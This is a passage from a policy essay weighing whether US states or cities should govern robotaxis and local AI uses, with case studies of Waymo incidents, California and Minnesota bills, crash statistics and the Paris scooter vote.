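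Waymo's pause outside California is voluntary, so the company can end it at any time unless another state acts. In California, Waymo must first show the DMV that it has taken "effective corrective actions". According to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), this means proving that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. The DMV has given no date for a decision.

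The DMV acted much faster than it had against Cruise, partly because it already had the May incidents on file and partly because other people could see the two November incidents for themselves. It did less well in July, when the cars went back onto the freeways before the fix worked. The DMV's statement says the November incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective actions. A recall does not guard against this, because the company writes the remedy. Waymo could have shown that the update was better on average than the old software without showing that it would recognise the next unusual set of cones.

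A power to ban automated vehicles would not have helped Burlingame or San Francisco here, because freeways belong to the state. The same cars also encounter cones and flaggers on surface streets, at lower speeds. The city's own crews are at risk there, but the city had no say.

### What California's cities did without the power

San Francisco's main tool has been its incident records. The League of California Cities told legislators that the city's fire department had reported at least 85 incidents between January 2023 and February 2024, about six a month, in which automated vehicles interfered with emergency responses or other operations. These records were valuable because the state collected little data of its own. According to the committee's analysis, the DMV required companies to report disengagements, in which the system hands over control, only under testing permits. Cruise had a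 deployment permit, so the state learned of many stalled cars only because San Francisco passed on 911 calls and social media posts.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic signals across much of San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stopped at intersections. A Mission District resident counted five at the intersection outside his apartment. Waymo told Fortune (2025) that its cars treat a dead signal as a four-way stop but that the scale of the outage had created unusual conditions.

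*Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (Conklin, 2026) reports over 1,500 stalls and waits of up to 53 minutes for help from the company. More than 60 cars had to be moved, two of them by first responders. Senator Dave Cortese's office, in *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, gives the figure as 1,500 vehicles, not stalls. Conklin's version is much more plausible, since one car can stall several times and the recall two weeks earlier covered only about twice that many vehicles nationwide.

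Similar delays have happened outside San Francisco. Cortese's office also describes a robotaxi that got stranded near a grass fire outside Redwood City in August 2025. A Highway Patrol officer needed about half an hour to get into it and move it.

In January 2026, before the service had started in San Diego, the board of the local transit system voted 12–1 to oppose any expansion without local oversight and to protest to both state agencies (Times of San Diego, 2026). The board also urged the legislature to restore communities' right to vote on whether the cars may operate. On 14 August, the Public Utilities Commission's staff approved Waymo's plan for a larger area that included San Diego.

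A month later, on 14 September, the city council unanimously passed a resolution urging the state to let cities decide "if and how" driverless cars operate, according to Voice of San Diego's *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026). Council members Sean Elo-Rivera and Marni von Wilpert led the push and appeared that day with transport workers and labour leaders, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Councilmembers want to slow down rollout of autonomous vehicles* (2026).

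The resolution was not binding, and it came two weeks after the legislature had passed its last bills of the session, so no law could follow until 2027. *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (Murga, 2026) reports that local transport officials renewed the call in November, after the freeway order and an incident at a San Diego trolley station. Their argument was now stronger, but Waymo's supporters could also cite the freeway order to show that a state agency had stepped in within a week.

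### SB 915 and SB 1246

California came fairly close to adopting a permit-but-not-prohibit clause in 2024. Cortese, who represents San Jose, introduced Senate Bill 915 that January. In April, the Teamsters (2024), who supported the bill, said it would let cities opt out of having automated vehicles at all. CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, opposed it, objecting that a company could not start in a city until the city had passed an ordinance approving its operations. Either provision would have let cities refuse automated vehicle services.

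The version the Assembly's transport committee analysed in June was weaker. Cities of at least 250,000 people could pass ordinances with maximum fares, "reasonable vehicle caps", limits on hours and penalties for blocking traffic. Smaller neighbouring cities could copy these ordinances. But no ordinance could ban the "safe operation" of automated vehicles.

After the October crash, a city that suspended Cruise could have relied on the word "safe" in the bill, arguing that it was banning unsafe operation, which the bill allowed. Cruise would have replied that the DMV had already found its cars safe when it issued the permit. It is unclear from the committee's summary whose judgment would count, and a court would probably have had to decide after the first serious crash. The Illinois clause does not include the word "safe", so a city there cannot make this argument.

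The Senate passed SB 915 by 26 votes to 9. The Assembly committee's staff then recommended removing nearly all of the bill's local powers. The staff acknowledged "legitimate concerns" about how the two state agencies had regulated the vehicles, but thought taxi-style rules were out of date and that cities might fine robotaxis for the revenue. Cortese withdrew the bill from its hearing on 17 June 2024. According to GovTech, he said the amendments would have gutted local control.

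Two years later, he succeeded with a bill that gave cities no rule-making power. Senate Bill 1246 passed the Assembly 65–11 and became law on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2028, when its main provisions start, a company must send a technician immediately after a crash or a blockage, or when an official asks for one. If a fault affects much of a fleet, the company must tell the affected cities where its cars are. Remote staff must be able to put cars without a steering wheel or pedals in neutral so that a crew can push them away.

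A city attorney will be able to sue a company that fails to do this, and the city keeps the money. A court may impose up to $5,000 for each failure to send a technician or notify the city, and up to $10,000 for each vehicle that obstructs an emergency for more than 30 minutes. If all of the 60 or so cars moved during the December outage had obstructed an emergency for that long, San Francisco could have won at most about $600,000 for the obstructions. It would probably have won much less, because the court may consider circumstances beyond the company's control, such as a power cut.

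The 30 minutes also start when an official requests a technician, not when the car stops. If a dispatcher spends 53 minutes trying to reach someone, the company could argue that the 30 minutes never started. That argument would be awkward because the law already requires companies to answer emergency calls within 30 seconds.

SB 1246 gives a company a reason to clear its cars quickly, but it does not let a city stop the service if the same problem happens the next day. If the outage had exposed a fault that would recur at every power cut, San Francisco could have sued each time, but only the state or Waymo could have taken the cars off the road.

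### The school buses under the Illinois clause

Suppose Illinois legalizes driverless taxis, and in their first school term in Chicago they pass stopped school buses 19 times. The city may regulate the taxis for traffic control but may not prohibit their use on its roadways. The table shows how a court would probably treat the city's options.

| Chicago's response | Likely result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
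| Ticket every violation | Survives | The rule binds all drivers |
| Have an officer wave robotaxis away from a bus | Survives | Directing traffic is the plainest form of traffic control |
| Close marked blocks near schools to robotaxis in bus hours | Probably survives | It is narrow, posted and aimed at the fault |
| Make companies report each violation within a day | Unclear | It is not traffic control, and depends on home rule and the rest of the code |
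| Bar robotaxis citywide during bus hours | Probably a ban | It covers every street through both rush hours |
| Suspend the service for 30 days | Probably a ban | Nobody could use the vehicles anywhere |
| Suspend it until the city is satisfied with the software | A ban | It has no end date, and the state has already licensed the system |

The third response shows how the clause helps a city. Chicago could publish a map of bus stops and pick-up times, put up signs and keep robotaxis off those blocks for perhaps 20 minutes at a time. Waymo could load the map into its software and carry passengers everywhere else. Austin could not impose even this restriction under full preemption. In the most common kind of incident, a fault shows up at particular places and times, so a city under the clause could protect people without stopping the service.

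The 30-day suspension is harder to judge. Chicago could argue that closing the streets to a dangerous vehicle for a month is traffic control, and that "prohibiting" means a lasting ban on the technology. A court might well accept that argument for a suspension of a day or two. For a 30-day suspension, it would probably count it against the city that the Illinois legislature, unlike Tennessee's in 2015, made no exception for safety.

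The clause mentions only ordinances, so Chicago's mayor might try to suspend the service by emergency order. The order would need a legal basis, and if that were a city ordinance, the company could argue that the ordinance was what prohibited the service. The mayor would have a stronger case under a state emergency law, but a run of traffic violations would be very unlikely to count as a disaster.

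The clause also does little to help a city find out whether a fix has worked. Waymo told Austin's school district that it had improved the software, but the district found from its own cameras that the fix had not worked. Chicago would also have to rely on its own cameras, or ask for the company's data without being sure it could require the company to provide it.

### Who knows more

Opponents of SB 915 argued that the state's agencies know more than any city council. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association and the California Chamber of Commerce said that the bill would discard a decade of experience, and that a company with both state approvals might still be unable to operate in a city with onerous rules. The agencies receive information that no city has, including safety plans and detailed trip data.

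The freeway order supports the case for state control because the DMV could connect the November incursions with those in May and judge a fault that every Waymo in California shared. If each city had to assess the same software, most would have nobody qualified to do it, and a company might face contradictory demands to change it.

The case for city control is that local agencies notice problems that companies and regulators can miss. San Francisco's firefighters recorded blockages that companies did not have to report to the DMV, and a school district's bus cameras caught a problem that a recall and an earlier software update had failed to fix. The people who see these problems also have reason to care about them, because the problems disrupt their work, as when a car parks across a fire hose.

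Local records are weak evidence of how often incidents happen. Austin's 19 cases would be one in 100 encounters with stopped school buses if Waymo's cars met 1,900 of them in those weeks, or one in 1,000 if they met 19,000. Only Waymo could provide the total, which matters to anyone deciding between a warning and a suspension. Some incidents can be judged without it, however, because drivers must stop for a school bus every time, and a child was in the road.

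SB 1246 will give the state some of the data it lacks. From July 2028, companies must give the DMV quarterly records of obstructions, immobilized cars and technicians' response times, and the DMV must publish summaries for each manufacturer. Cities will then be able to check their own logs against the companies' data.

Neither argument explains why one level of government should control every step. A city usually learns of an incident first and reaches the scene fastest, while a state agency is better placed to judge a software fix and decide when the cars may return. California's geofencing rule already divides the work this way for fires and floods, since a local official gives a short order without having to prove anything about the software.

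A legislature could extend the same idea by letting a city stop a service citywide for, say, 72 hours after a serious incident. The city would have to send the state its evidence at once, and the state would have to confirm or lift the order before it expired. The city could use this power only once for the same fault, so that it could not impose a ban through repeated orders.

A mistaken order would cost the company three days of fares in one city. If San Francisco had issued such an order on 3 October 2023, Cruise would have had to explain itself to the DMV by the 6th, perhaps by showing it the whole video. Waymo would have had to answer Austin's school district in November 2025 instead of declining its request, if the state had had an agency ready to rule on it. The Illinois clause does not allow such an order, so the legislature would have to amend it.

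## Which voters should decide

San Diego's council wants California's cities, not two state agencies, to decide whether driverless cars may operate. Both arrangements are democratic, since the agencies get their powers from a legislature that San Diego's voters help to elect. But state control also gives voters in the rest of California a say over what happens in San Diego.

Democratic control can mean a direct vote by the people affected, such as Austin's 2016 vote on its rules for Uber and Lyft, or a decision by a council that answers to them, as in Minneapolis. It can also mean a decision by a state legislature, which answers to many more people, most of whom live elsewhere. Minneapolis has about 7 percent of Minnesota's population, so it will usually lose in the legislature when it disagrees with the rest of the state.

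Denton's voters banned fracking in November 2014, and six months later the Texas legislature, which those voters had also helped elect, took away the city's power to do so. It is more useful to ask how much of the benefit and harm falls inside the city, and who will weigh them better, than to ask which decision was democratic.

### Minnesota's HF 3513

In early 2026, Republican Representative Jon Koznick sponsored HF 3513, the bill whose preemption section Minneapolis's lobbyist opposed. That section, Section 17, would have imposed full preemption by barring local governments from adding requirements or restrictions and from charging for licences and permits.

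Two associations of cities wrote to the House transport committee on 3 March. Finn (2026), writing for the League of Minnesota Cities and its 842 members, supported a state framework with minimum insurance and rules for passenger services, but asked the committee to remove or modify section 17. Zahrt (2026) made the same request for more than 100 cities outside the Minneapolis–St. Paul area, saying that local leaders needed to be able to promote safety and manage congestion. Neither letter mentions a ban, and a clause letting cities regulate the technology but not ban it would have given both groups most of what they wanted.

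Eighteen people testified the next day, according to the Minnesota House's *Minnesota’s move to autonomous vehicles stalls in transportation committee* (2026). Advocates for disabled people said the cars could free disabled riders from discrimination by rideshare drivers, and some who had ridden in Waymos elsewhere said they had felt safer than on some rideshare trips at home. Three rideshare drivers objected that the cars could not handle a passenger's emergency and had not been proven in Minnesota's cold and snow. Koznick said the bill offered "a clear and predictable framework".

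In *Reason Foundation Comments on House File 3513*, Scribner (2026) defended the bill on behalf of the libertarian think tank. He argued that a statewide policy based on nondiscrimination preserves local governments' traditional power to manage roads and traffic. ALEC's model act rests on the same principle.

The motion to approve the bill failed on a party-line vote in an evenly divided House. Republicans had repeatedly voted down Democratic amendments, including one that would have required wheelchair-accessible vehicles, according to Mass Transit's *Bill to smooth arrival of Waymo, other self-driving vehicles*. A rival bill would have created an advisory board to study the cars' effects, set up state permits and required a human operator in the meantime, according to KAXE's *Self-driving car regulations stall in Minnesota House committee* (2026). FastDemocracy's *HF 3513* (2026) lists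 no action on Koznick's bill after 16 April.

In November, the Democrats won the House, which gave them full control of the legislature. The next bill may therefore leave cities more power, though Koznick's bill had a Democratic cosponsor.

### The argument for barring local bans

Supporters of a single state rule argue that trips and networks cross city lines, that differing local rules raise costs, that automated driving prevents injuries, so delaying it harms people, and that local governments tend to protect incumbents. They conclude that no city should be able to refuse the technology, but these claims do not all support the same law.

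Suppose a region has five towns of equal population, and every trip is equally likely to start and end in any of them. If one town refuses robotaxis, robotaxis can't make 36 percent of the region's trips, though the town has only 20 percent of the people. Almost all of the lost trips would have started or ended in a town that allows robotaxis. Real trips are shorter and often stay within one town, so the actual loss would be smaller.

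This is a good reason to stop one suburb from breaking up a regional network. It is a weaker reason to stop a large city from banning the technology, since most trips there stay within the city, and almost no reason to stop a ban on sidewalk robots that deliver meals a few blocks away. A legislature could also protect most cross-border trips while still allowing local bans. New York's ridesharing law, for instance, lets counties ban pick-ups but not drop-offs.

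The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association made the argument about costs in a letter to the Minnesota committee on 17 March. It warned of a "patchwork" of different standards in each municipality, and said that 26 other states had adopted a framework like HF 3513's. But a company can comply with a ban by staying away, which costs it only the lost business, while differing rules on fleet size, fares and trip data require lawyers and software changes in every city. The patchwork argument therefore supports full preemption much better than it supports a permit-but-not-prohibit clause, which prevents bans but leaves the differing rules in place.

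In an interview with The Regulatory Review, *The Road Ahead for Autonomous Vehicle Regulation*, Harvard public policy lecturer Mark Fagan argues that the federal government should certify the safety of autonomous vehicles, because a single standard saves the industry money and protects the public. He would have states control how the vehicles operate, partly so that they can try different models and learn which works. He would still let local governments limit where the cars pick up and drop off passengers.

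Fagan's reason for letting states experiment also applies to cities. But several cities often share one robotaxi service area, while few service areas cross a state line. Differences between city rules are therefore probably more burdensome than differences between state rules, though nobody in the Minnesota debate quantified this.

### Do robotaxis prevent injuries?

The claim that delay harms people depends on crash data, and the data on Waymo are strong. Waymo's published comparison covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

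| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human drivers' crashes per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

In total, Waymo's cars were in about 180 crashes with a reported injury. Human drivers covering the same distance would have been in a little over 1,000.

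Waymo counted its own crashes using the reports it must file with NHTSA. For the human rate, its researchers used police-reported crashes in the same counties, excluding freeways, and gave more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most. They also raised the human injury rate because about 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent.

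The best independent check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger 2026), a preprint from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). It covers about 50 million miles that Waymo drove without a human driver from 2021 to 2024, using the company's own mileage figures. Three researchers read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Sixty-four of Waymo's driverless crashes met that standard, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers. Allowing for chance, the true reduction was probably between 60 and 75 percent.

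*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an insurance study covering 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers as a whole. Waymo's cars are newer than many of those people drive, so the study also compared Waymo with drivers of the latest cars and found 90 percent fewer bodily-injury claims.

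Some of the reduction in injuries comes from empty cars, since 31 of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS sample had nobody inside. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) compared driverless crashes from all companies with a national sample of police-reported crashes. Someone was hurt in 28 percent of the driverless crashes and 66 percent of the human-driven ones. When Jang counted only driverless cars with people inside, the driverless figure rose to 44 percent, so empty cars explained about 42 percent of the gap. Having fewer people at risk is still a benefit, but Teoh and colleagues note that empty cars could reduce or even reverse it if they add to traffic.

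### What the averages cannot tell one city

The city figures vary much more than the averages. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles, 35 percent lower in San Francisco and 3 percent higher in Austin. The Austin figure comes from two crashes in about 555,000 miles, a distance that Collision Repair Mag reported. One crash fewer would have put Waymo's Austin rate about 48 percent below the human rate, and one more would have put it about 55 percent above.

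The choice of comparison matters most in San Francisco. Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes there than human drivers, while the IIHS figures work out to 76 percent fewer. The two sources differ far more on the human crash rate than on Waymo's. IIHS puts the human rate at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo puts it at 6.71, about five times as high. IIHS used the whole urbanized area around the city. Waymo used the county, weighted toward the streets its cars use, and added unreported crashes. Waymo's method is closer to what a city council needs to know, because crowded streets have more crashes.

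A new city will also wait a long time for its own evidence. Waymo reports 100 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had about two over the 8.6 million miles its cars had driven there. Cars as dangerous as human drivers would have a 15 percent chance of having none. Waymo's cars would have to drive about 14 million miles in Atlanta without a serious-injury crash to bring that chance down to 5 percent.

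Minneapolis would face a further difficulty, because Waymo acknowledges that the cities in its comparison get no appreciable snow. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to new locations or other companies. Only Waymo publishes enough mileage to calculate a crash rate, so a council considering Tesla or Zoox would have no comparable figure. IIHS president David Harkey said in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that federal data collection isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

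Crash rates also leave out much of what cities complain about, such as robotaxis that block fire engines and Austin's 19 school-bus cases, which involved no collisions.

Our Streets (2026), a Minnesota campaign group, argued that there was "no rush" to pass a bill. Waymo's Austin figures suggest that waiting leads to more injury crashes. By June 2026 its cars had driven about 21 million miles there and had been in about 11 injury crashes, while human drivers would have been in about 68 over the same distance. Refusing the service would have meant about 57 more vehicles in injury crashes if every Waymo mile replaced a mile by a human driver, and about 23 more if only half did.

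But most of those injuries would have happened to people in Austin, whom the council represents. So the crash data are a better argument for a city to accept robotaxis than for a state to take the decision away from it. To justify preemption, the state would also have to show that councils weigh such injuries badly.

### Are councils captured?

The claim about incumbents is meant to show that. In Minneapolis, the sponsors of the human-monitor ordinance said openly that they wanted to protect rideshare drivers. Fagan expects the drivers' political influence to slow robotaxis, though perhaps not to stop them.

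A regulator is captured when it serves an industry instead of the public. Rideshare drivers are part of the public, so a council that considers their jobs is doing what many of its voters want. It would be fair to call the council captured if it ignored the riders who would gain from self-driving cars, or disguised a jobs measure as a safety rule. The second criticism partly applies to the Minneapolis ordinance, because requiring a monitor in every car would have protected jobs even after the cars had been shown to be safe.

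Moving the decision to the state does not remove pressure from interest groups. Uber lobbied in most states, and the Teamsters campaign in state capitals as well as city halls. The law that Brandeis defended in 1932, which protected existing ice makers, was an Oklahoma state law.

### The argument for letting a city refuse

Defenders of local bans also argue that people who bear a risk should consent to it, that residents take their complaints to the council, that companies lobby state legislatures too, and that a city can reverse a ban.

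In *Urban Robotics* (2018), Woo, Whittington and Arkin make a version of the consent argument. They see cities as the best places to experiment with robots because the robots and the streets they use have to be designed together. They write that preemption, at its worst, "threatens to revoke the rights of the persons" whom a company asks to live with the risk and cost.

A city's consent is only the consent of its majority. Commuters bear the risk without a vote. A blind resident told Minneapolis's council that human drivers cancel his rides, and if other residents refused driverless cars, he would lose a service he might want. Nobody asks residents to consent to human drivers, who are much more dangerous according to Waymo's figures. The consent argument is therefore strongest when a company wants to use a city as a test site and nobody knows the risk. It was a better argument in 2018 than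 it is in Phoenix now, after 92 million miles, but it still has force in a snowy city or for a company that publishes no mileage.

Complaints do reach city officials first, as San Francisco's fire department records and Austin's bus cameras showed, but they can also distort a decision. After Waymo's cars killed animals in San Francisco, city supervisor Jackie Fielder urged the state to let residents vote on whether the cars may operate, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows*. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety officials, warned in Smart Cities Dive against "overreactions caused by a single viral video". His warning is reasonable because nobody calls the council about a crash that was avoided, so a council that hears only complaints will undercount the injuries that robotaxis prevent.

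The main scholarly account of lobbying is Briffault's *The Challenge of the New Preemption* (2018). He describes a more aggressive kind of preemption that spread over the previous decade, on subjects from firearms to plastic bags, sometimes with penalties for cities that disobeyed. He links the trend to conflict between Republican states and their Democratic cities. Briffault concedes that existing law gives cities few ways to fight back, but he argues from the widespread adoption of home rule that courts should strike down the most extreme measures.

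His explanation of automated vehicle rules fits Texas well, but it fits California less well, because Democrats run both the state and San Francisco and cities there still have no say. Industry lobbying and the legislature's trust in its own agencies explain California better than party conflict does.

Companies also have a good reason to concentrate on legislatures, because under HF 3513 one victory in the state capitol would have settled the matter for all 842 cities in the League. But this shows only that a state law may be bad. A legislature has more members to persuade than a council, and it can hire more experts. Briffault himself asks whether both sides use arguments about local power mainly as a means to other ends. A fair test for anyone who defends Minneapolis's right to refuse robotaxis is whether they would also defend a conservative town's right to refuse something they like.

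Bans are legally reversible. A council can repeal one at its next meeting, while a service that thousands of people use every day is much harder to remove, as in Austin, where many residents missed Uber. But the injuries that happen during a ban are permanent, and the loss of the company may be too. Bans also last through neglect, because somebody has to put the question to a vote again. Colorado's broadband restrictions similarly stayed in place in towns that never voted to opt out.

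### The Paris scooter vote

In 2023 Paris let its residents vote on whether to keep rental scooters. No national law kept the city from refusing them, so the vote was about how the city should use its power. Three companies ran the scooters under an agreement for the use of public space. Anne Hidalgo, then the mayor, mentioned the agreement in *Communication relative à la votation du 2 avril 2023* (Hidalgo, 2023), where she presented the vote as the city's first of its kind.

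On Sunday, 2 April, Parisians could vote for or against shared e-scooters at 203 polling stations. They voted against them by 91,385 to 11,256, or 89.03 percent to 10.97 (City of Paris, 2023). Only 103,084 of the 1,382,322 people on the electoral roll voted, according to Future Transport News' *89.03% of voters in Paris opt to ban shared e-scooters*. That is a turnout of about 7.5 percent, less than half of Austin's 17 percent in 2016.

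The Paris city government treated the vote as binding, according to DW's *Paris to ban e-scooters, despite tiny voter turnout* (2023). It let the rental companies' contracts run out at the end of August, and the ban on rentals began on 1 September, according to DW's *Paris bids rental e-scooters 'adieu'* (2023). People could still ride their own scooters.

Hidalgo called the result a victory for local democracy. Sylvain Maillard, a deputy from President Macron's party, told the Assemblée nationale that it was a fiasco. He objected that the city had allowed no online or proxy voting and had opened very few polling stations. He said young Parisians had lost out.

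Votes against scooters came from 6.6 percent of registered voters. Bairin and Ataman, reporting for CNN, quoted the operators as saying they had 400,000 users a month. Another 80,000 votes for scooters would have produced a tie, so a fifth of the users could have saved the service by voting for it. Many of them probably couldn't vote because they were tourists, too young or not registered.

Higher turnout would probably have narrowed the margin but might not have changed the result. If 40 percent of registered voters had taken part, the additional voters would have had to favour scooters by about 59 to 41 for the scooters to stay. The vote showed that opponents cared more, which is relevant to a decision about public space, but it did not reliably measure what most Parisians wanted. Voters also had no middle option, such as fewer scooters or fixed parking bays.

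Surveys can have the same weakness, as the one on delivery robots in Chicago's 1st Ward did. A random sample would solve that problem, but the wording would still matter. "Do you want robotaxis in your city?" and "Should the city or the state decide?" are separate questions. A resident could sensibly answer "no" to the first and "the state" to the second, for example because a ban in her suburb alone wouldn't keep robotaxis off the regional roads she drives to work. A poll with only the first question is therefore weak evidence of whether residents support preemption.

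### Compromises between a ban and no ban

A state could let cities refuse a service, but only for a limited time. After that, the service could start unless the state changed the law. This limit addresses the objection that bans last through neglect, because the company would not have to persuade anyone to reopen the question.

The right length for a refusal depends on what the city is waiting to learn. Two winters would be enough for Minneapolis to see how the cars drive on snow, as long as some snowy city allows them. If Minneapolis, Milwaukee and Buffalo all refused at once, none of them would produce the evidence they were all waiting for. A state could avoid this by letting a city refuse only if it allowed a trial with human monitors, which is roughly what Waymo was already doing in Minneapolis. The state would also need to forbid cities from renewing a refusal for the same reason, or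 a city could turn a two-year refusal into a permanent ban by renewing it repeatedly.

Another design would let a city ban a service only if it published its reasons and a state body approved them. DE2, an amendment to HF 3513, contained a mild version. It would have let a city, by ordinance, ask for the suspension of a company's state permit after "multiple violations of local ordinances". The industry association opposed this in its March letter, arguing that permits should depend on one statewide standard. The objection is weak against the requests, since the state would still decide and could apply the same standard to every city, but stronger against the ordinances behind them, which could differ from city to city.

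The result of a state review would depend mostly on what the city had to prove. Austin would lose if it had to show that Waymo's cars injure more people than human drivers do, but it would have had a good case in November 2025 if it only had to show that the cars repeatedly broke a rule that protects children and that the company had failed to fix the fault. Iowa's hazard test for delivery robots is closer to the second standard. The review would also need a deadline, because delay would favour whichever side benefits from the existing rule.

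A city could also ban a service only in certain zones. This fits the consent argument, because the people nearest to the risk have the most say, and it would disrupt trips across the region less than a citywide ban would. Robotaxi companies already map where their cars may go, so adding a few more boundaries would take little effort. Keeping robotaxis out of the area around a Minneapolis hospital or stadium would leave most of the network intact.

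Exclusion zones have their own fairness problem, because the neighbourhoods that win exclusion will tend to be the ones whose residents answer surveys and attend meetings. If robots may not use one ward's sidewalks, companies may send more of them through the next ward, where people may object just as much but have less time to organise. A state that allowed exclusion zones could have cities check trip data for this, as Portland did with its scooters. It could also require cities to publish their criteria, such as crowding or sidewalk width, and limit the share of a city that the zones may cover.

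## Software agents and federal limits on local AI rules

A city can keep robotaxis away from a hospital by setting a geographic boundary, but a boundary wouldn't keep out an AI agent that exists only as software. AI agents are systems that take actions by themselves, and some book travel, screen job applicants or set prices. An agent that rejects an applicant in Philadelphia may run on computers in Virginia for a company in Texas. What Philadelphia can do about it depends partly on what counts as operating in the city. It also depends on Congress and the president, who have tried since 2025 to limit what states and cities may require of AI.

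### Where an AI agent operates

"Where" can mean the location of the machine, the person affected or the computing. For a robotaxi, all three are usually in the same city, because the car and the people it carries or might hit are on the city's streets, and the computers that steer it are on board. For software that sets rents, only the tenant is certain to be in the city.

| Technology | Machine in the city | People affected in the city | Computing in the city | City's main lever |
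|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Streets and kerbs |
| Face-recognition camera in a shop | Yes | Yes | Often not | Rules for shops |
| Rent-setting software | No | Yes | Usually not | Rules and licences for landlords |
| Hiring software | No | Yes | Usually not | Rules for employers |
| Data centre | Yes | Neighbours, but few of the users | Yes | Land use |

A city can also decide what it buys and uses itself. Bauer and colleagues report that Fort Worth, Texas, set aside $250,000 in its 2024 budget for a one-year trial of AI that checks streetlights using vehicle camera footage. The city could instead have declined to buy the system.

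New York City began enforcing its law on hiring software in July 2023. Employers must have an independent auditor test the software for bias before they use it, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software. The city applies the law to jobs based at least part of the time in a New York office, remote jobs attached to such an office, and employment agencies in the city. The law applies wherever the software runs, because the city can regulate the employer.

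A city has much less power when none of the businesses involved are local. If a resident's software agent books the wrong flight, and the agent's maker, the airline and the servers are all elsewhere, the city has no business to license or inspect.

States also limit these levers. Bauer and colleagues found that by 2023, 17 states had laws on how local governments may use facial recognition. Twenty-six states had laws on AI more generally, but in only six did those laws affect local governments, and four of the six gave them more authority or money.

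### Bans on facial recognition

In May 2019, San Francisco became the first large American city to ban facial recognition. The ordinance covers only the city's own departments, including the police, so shops and residents may still use the technology. A city can usually decide what its own staff may use, so the ban was hard to challenge in court, but police could get around it. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco officers had asked neighbouring forces, which the ban did not cover, to run searches for them. In March 2024, the city's voters also weakened the wider system of approvals for police surveillance technology.

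Portland, Oregon, passed two ordinances on face recognition in September 2020. One restricts the city's own bureaus. The other, which took effect in January 2021, bars private companies from using the technology in places open to the public, such as shops and hotels, with exceptions for uses such as unlocking one's own phone. People harmed by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 a day, whichever is greater.

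A clause letting cities regulate facial recognition but not prohibit it would override Portland's ban on its use by private businesses, because the ban stops every shop in the city from identifying customers this way. Portland could still require a sign at the door and quick deletion of the images. A rule requiring each customer's consent would be harder to defend, because shops mostly want the cameras to spot known shoplifters, who would never consent. For that purpose, the rule would be an effective prohibition.

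San Francisco's ban would probably survive because it limits only the city. Federal courts make a similar distinction in preemption cases, where a government that only chooses what to buy is not regulating. A state legislature could still write a clause protecting use by local police, but the state would then be deciding what equipment a city's officers may use against the wishes of the council that pays them.

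### Bans on rent-setting software

Rent-setting programs collect data from many landlords and recommend a rent to each. Critics argue that this lets competing landlords raise rents together without meeting. San Francisco banned the practice in 2024, and Philadelphia and Minneapolis followed. San Francisco's ordinance covers software that uses competitors' non-public data on rents or occupancy, and it applies to both the companies that sell the software and the landlords who use it. Landlords may still use programs that work from public listings.

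RealPage, the best-known supplier, sued Berkeley, California, in April 2025, arguing that a recommended rent is a form of advice and that the city's ban therefore restricted its speech. Berkeley postponed enforcing the ban. In October 2025 New York became the first state to ban the practice, and RealPage sued there the next month.

Whether a permit-but-not-prohibit clause would override these city bans depends on how the clause defined the technology. San Francisco's ordinance would look like a regulation if the clause protected "rent-setting software", because the ordinance removes one kind of data and leaves the software legal, but it would be a ban if the clause protected software that pools landlords' private data. RealPage's conduct supports treating the ordinance as a regulation. In November 2025, the company agreed to a proposed settlement with the US Justice Department that would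 let it train its models on private data only if the data is at least a year old. A company that can work with old data can probably work with public data, though its recommendations may be worse.

Landlords in the more than 30 states that forbid local rent control could also argue that a ban on rent-setting software is a form of rent control and is therefore preempted by state law. That argument is weak because the ban limits how landlords set rents, not how high rents can be.

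### Moratoria on data centres

A data centre is nearly the opposite of rent-setting software, because the computing is in the city but most of its users are elsewhere. Its neighbours get the noise and the demand for water and electricity. In August 2025, the council of St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year moratorium on new data centres after residents objected to a large project near the wells that supply the city's drinking water. The developer had already withdrawn, which removed the most obvious challenger to the moratorium. Extending the moratorium would take another vote. Several counties in Georgia adopted shorter pauses that year.

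A clause protecting the use of AI in a city would not affect a data centre moratorium like the one in St. Charles, because residents could still use any AI service. If a state protected data centres instead, a court would have to decide whether a pause counts as a ban. The St. Charles pause lasts one year, while the fracking moratorium that Fort Collins lost in court was for five, and time to study a zoning question is an ordinary reason for delay. But a council that renewed the pause every August would soon be unable to justify it as time for study.

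Moratoria therefore give residents a say over the local costs of AI and almost none over what AI systems do to them.

### The ten-year moratorium of 2025

In May 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have suspended most state and local AI laws for ten years. It would have barred any state "or political subdivision" from enforcing a law that limited, restricted or otherwise regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. A robotaxi's software is an AI system, so the moratorium would have covered local rules for robotaxis as well as for hiring software.

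The bill exempted laws from preemption if their "primary purpose and effect" was to remove legal obstacles to AI or make it easier to deploy. It also exempted general laws that treated AI like comparable systems. A city could therefore have sped up permits for robotaxi companies but could not have capped their fleets.

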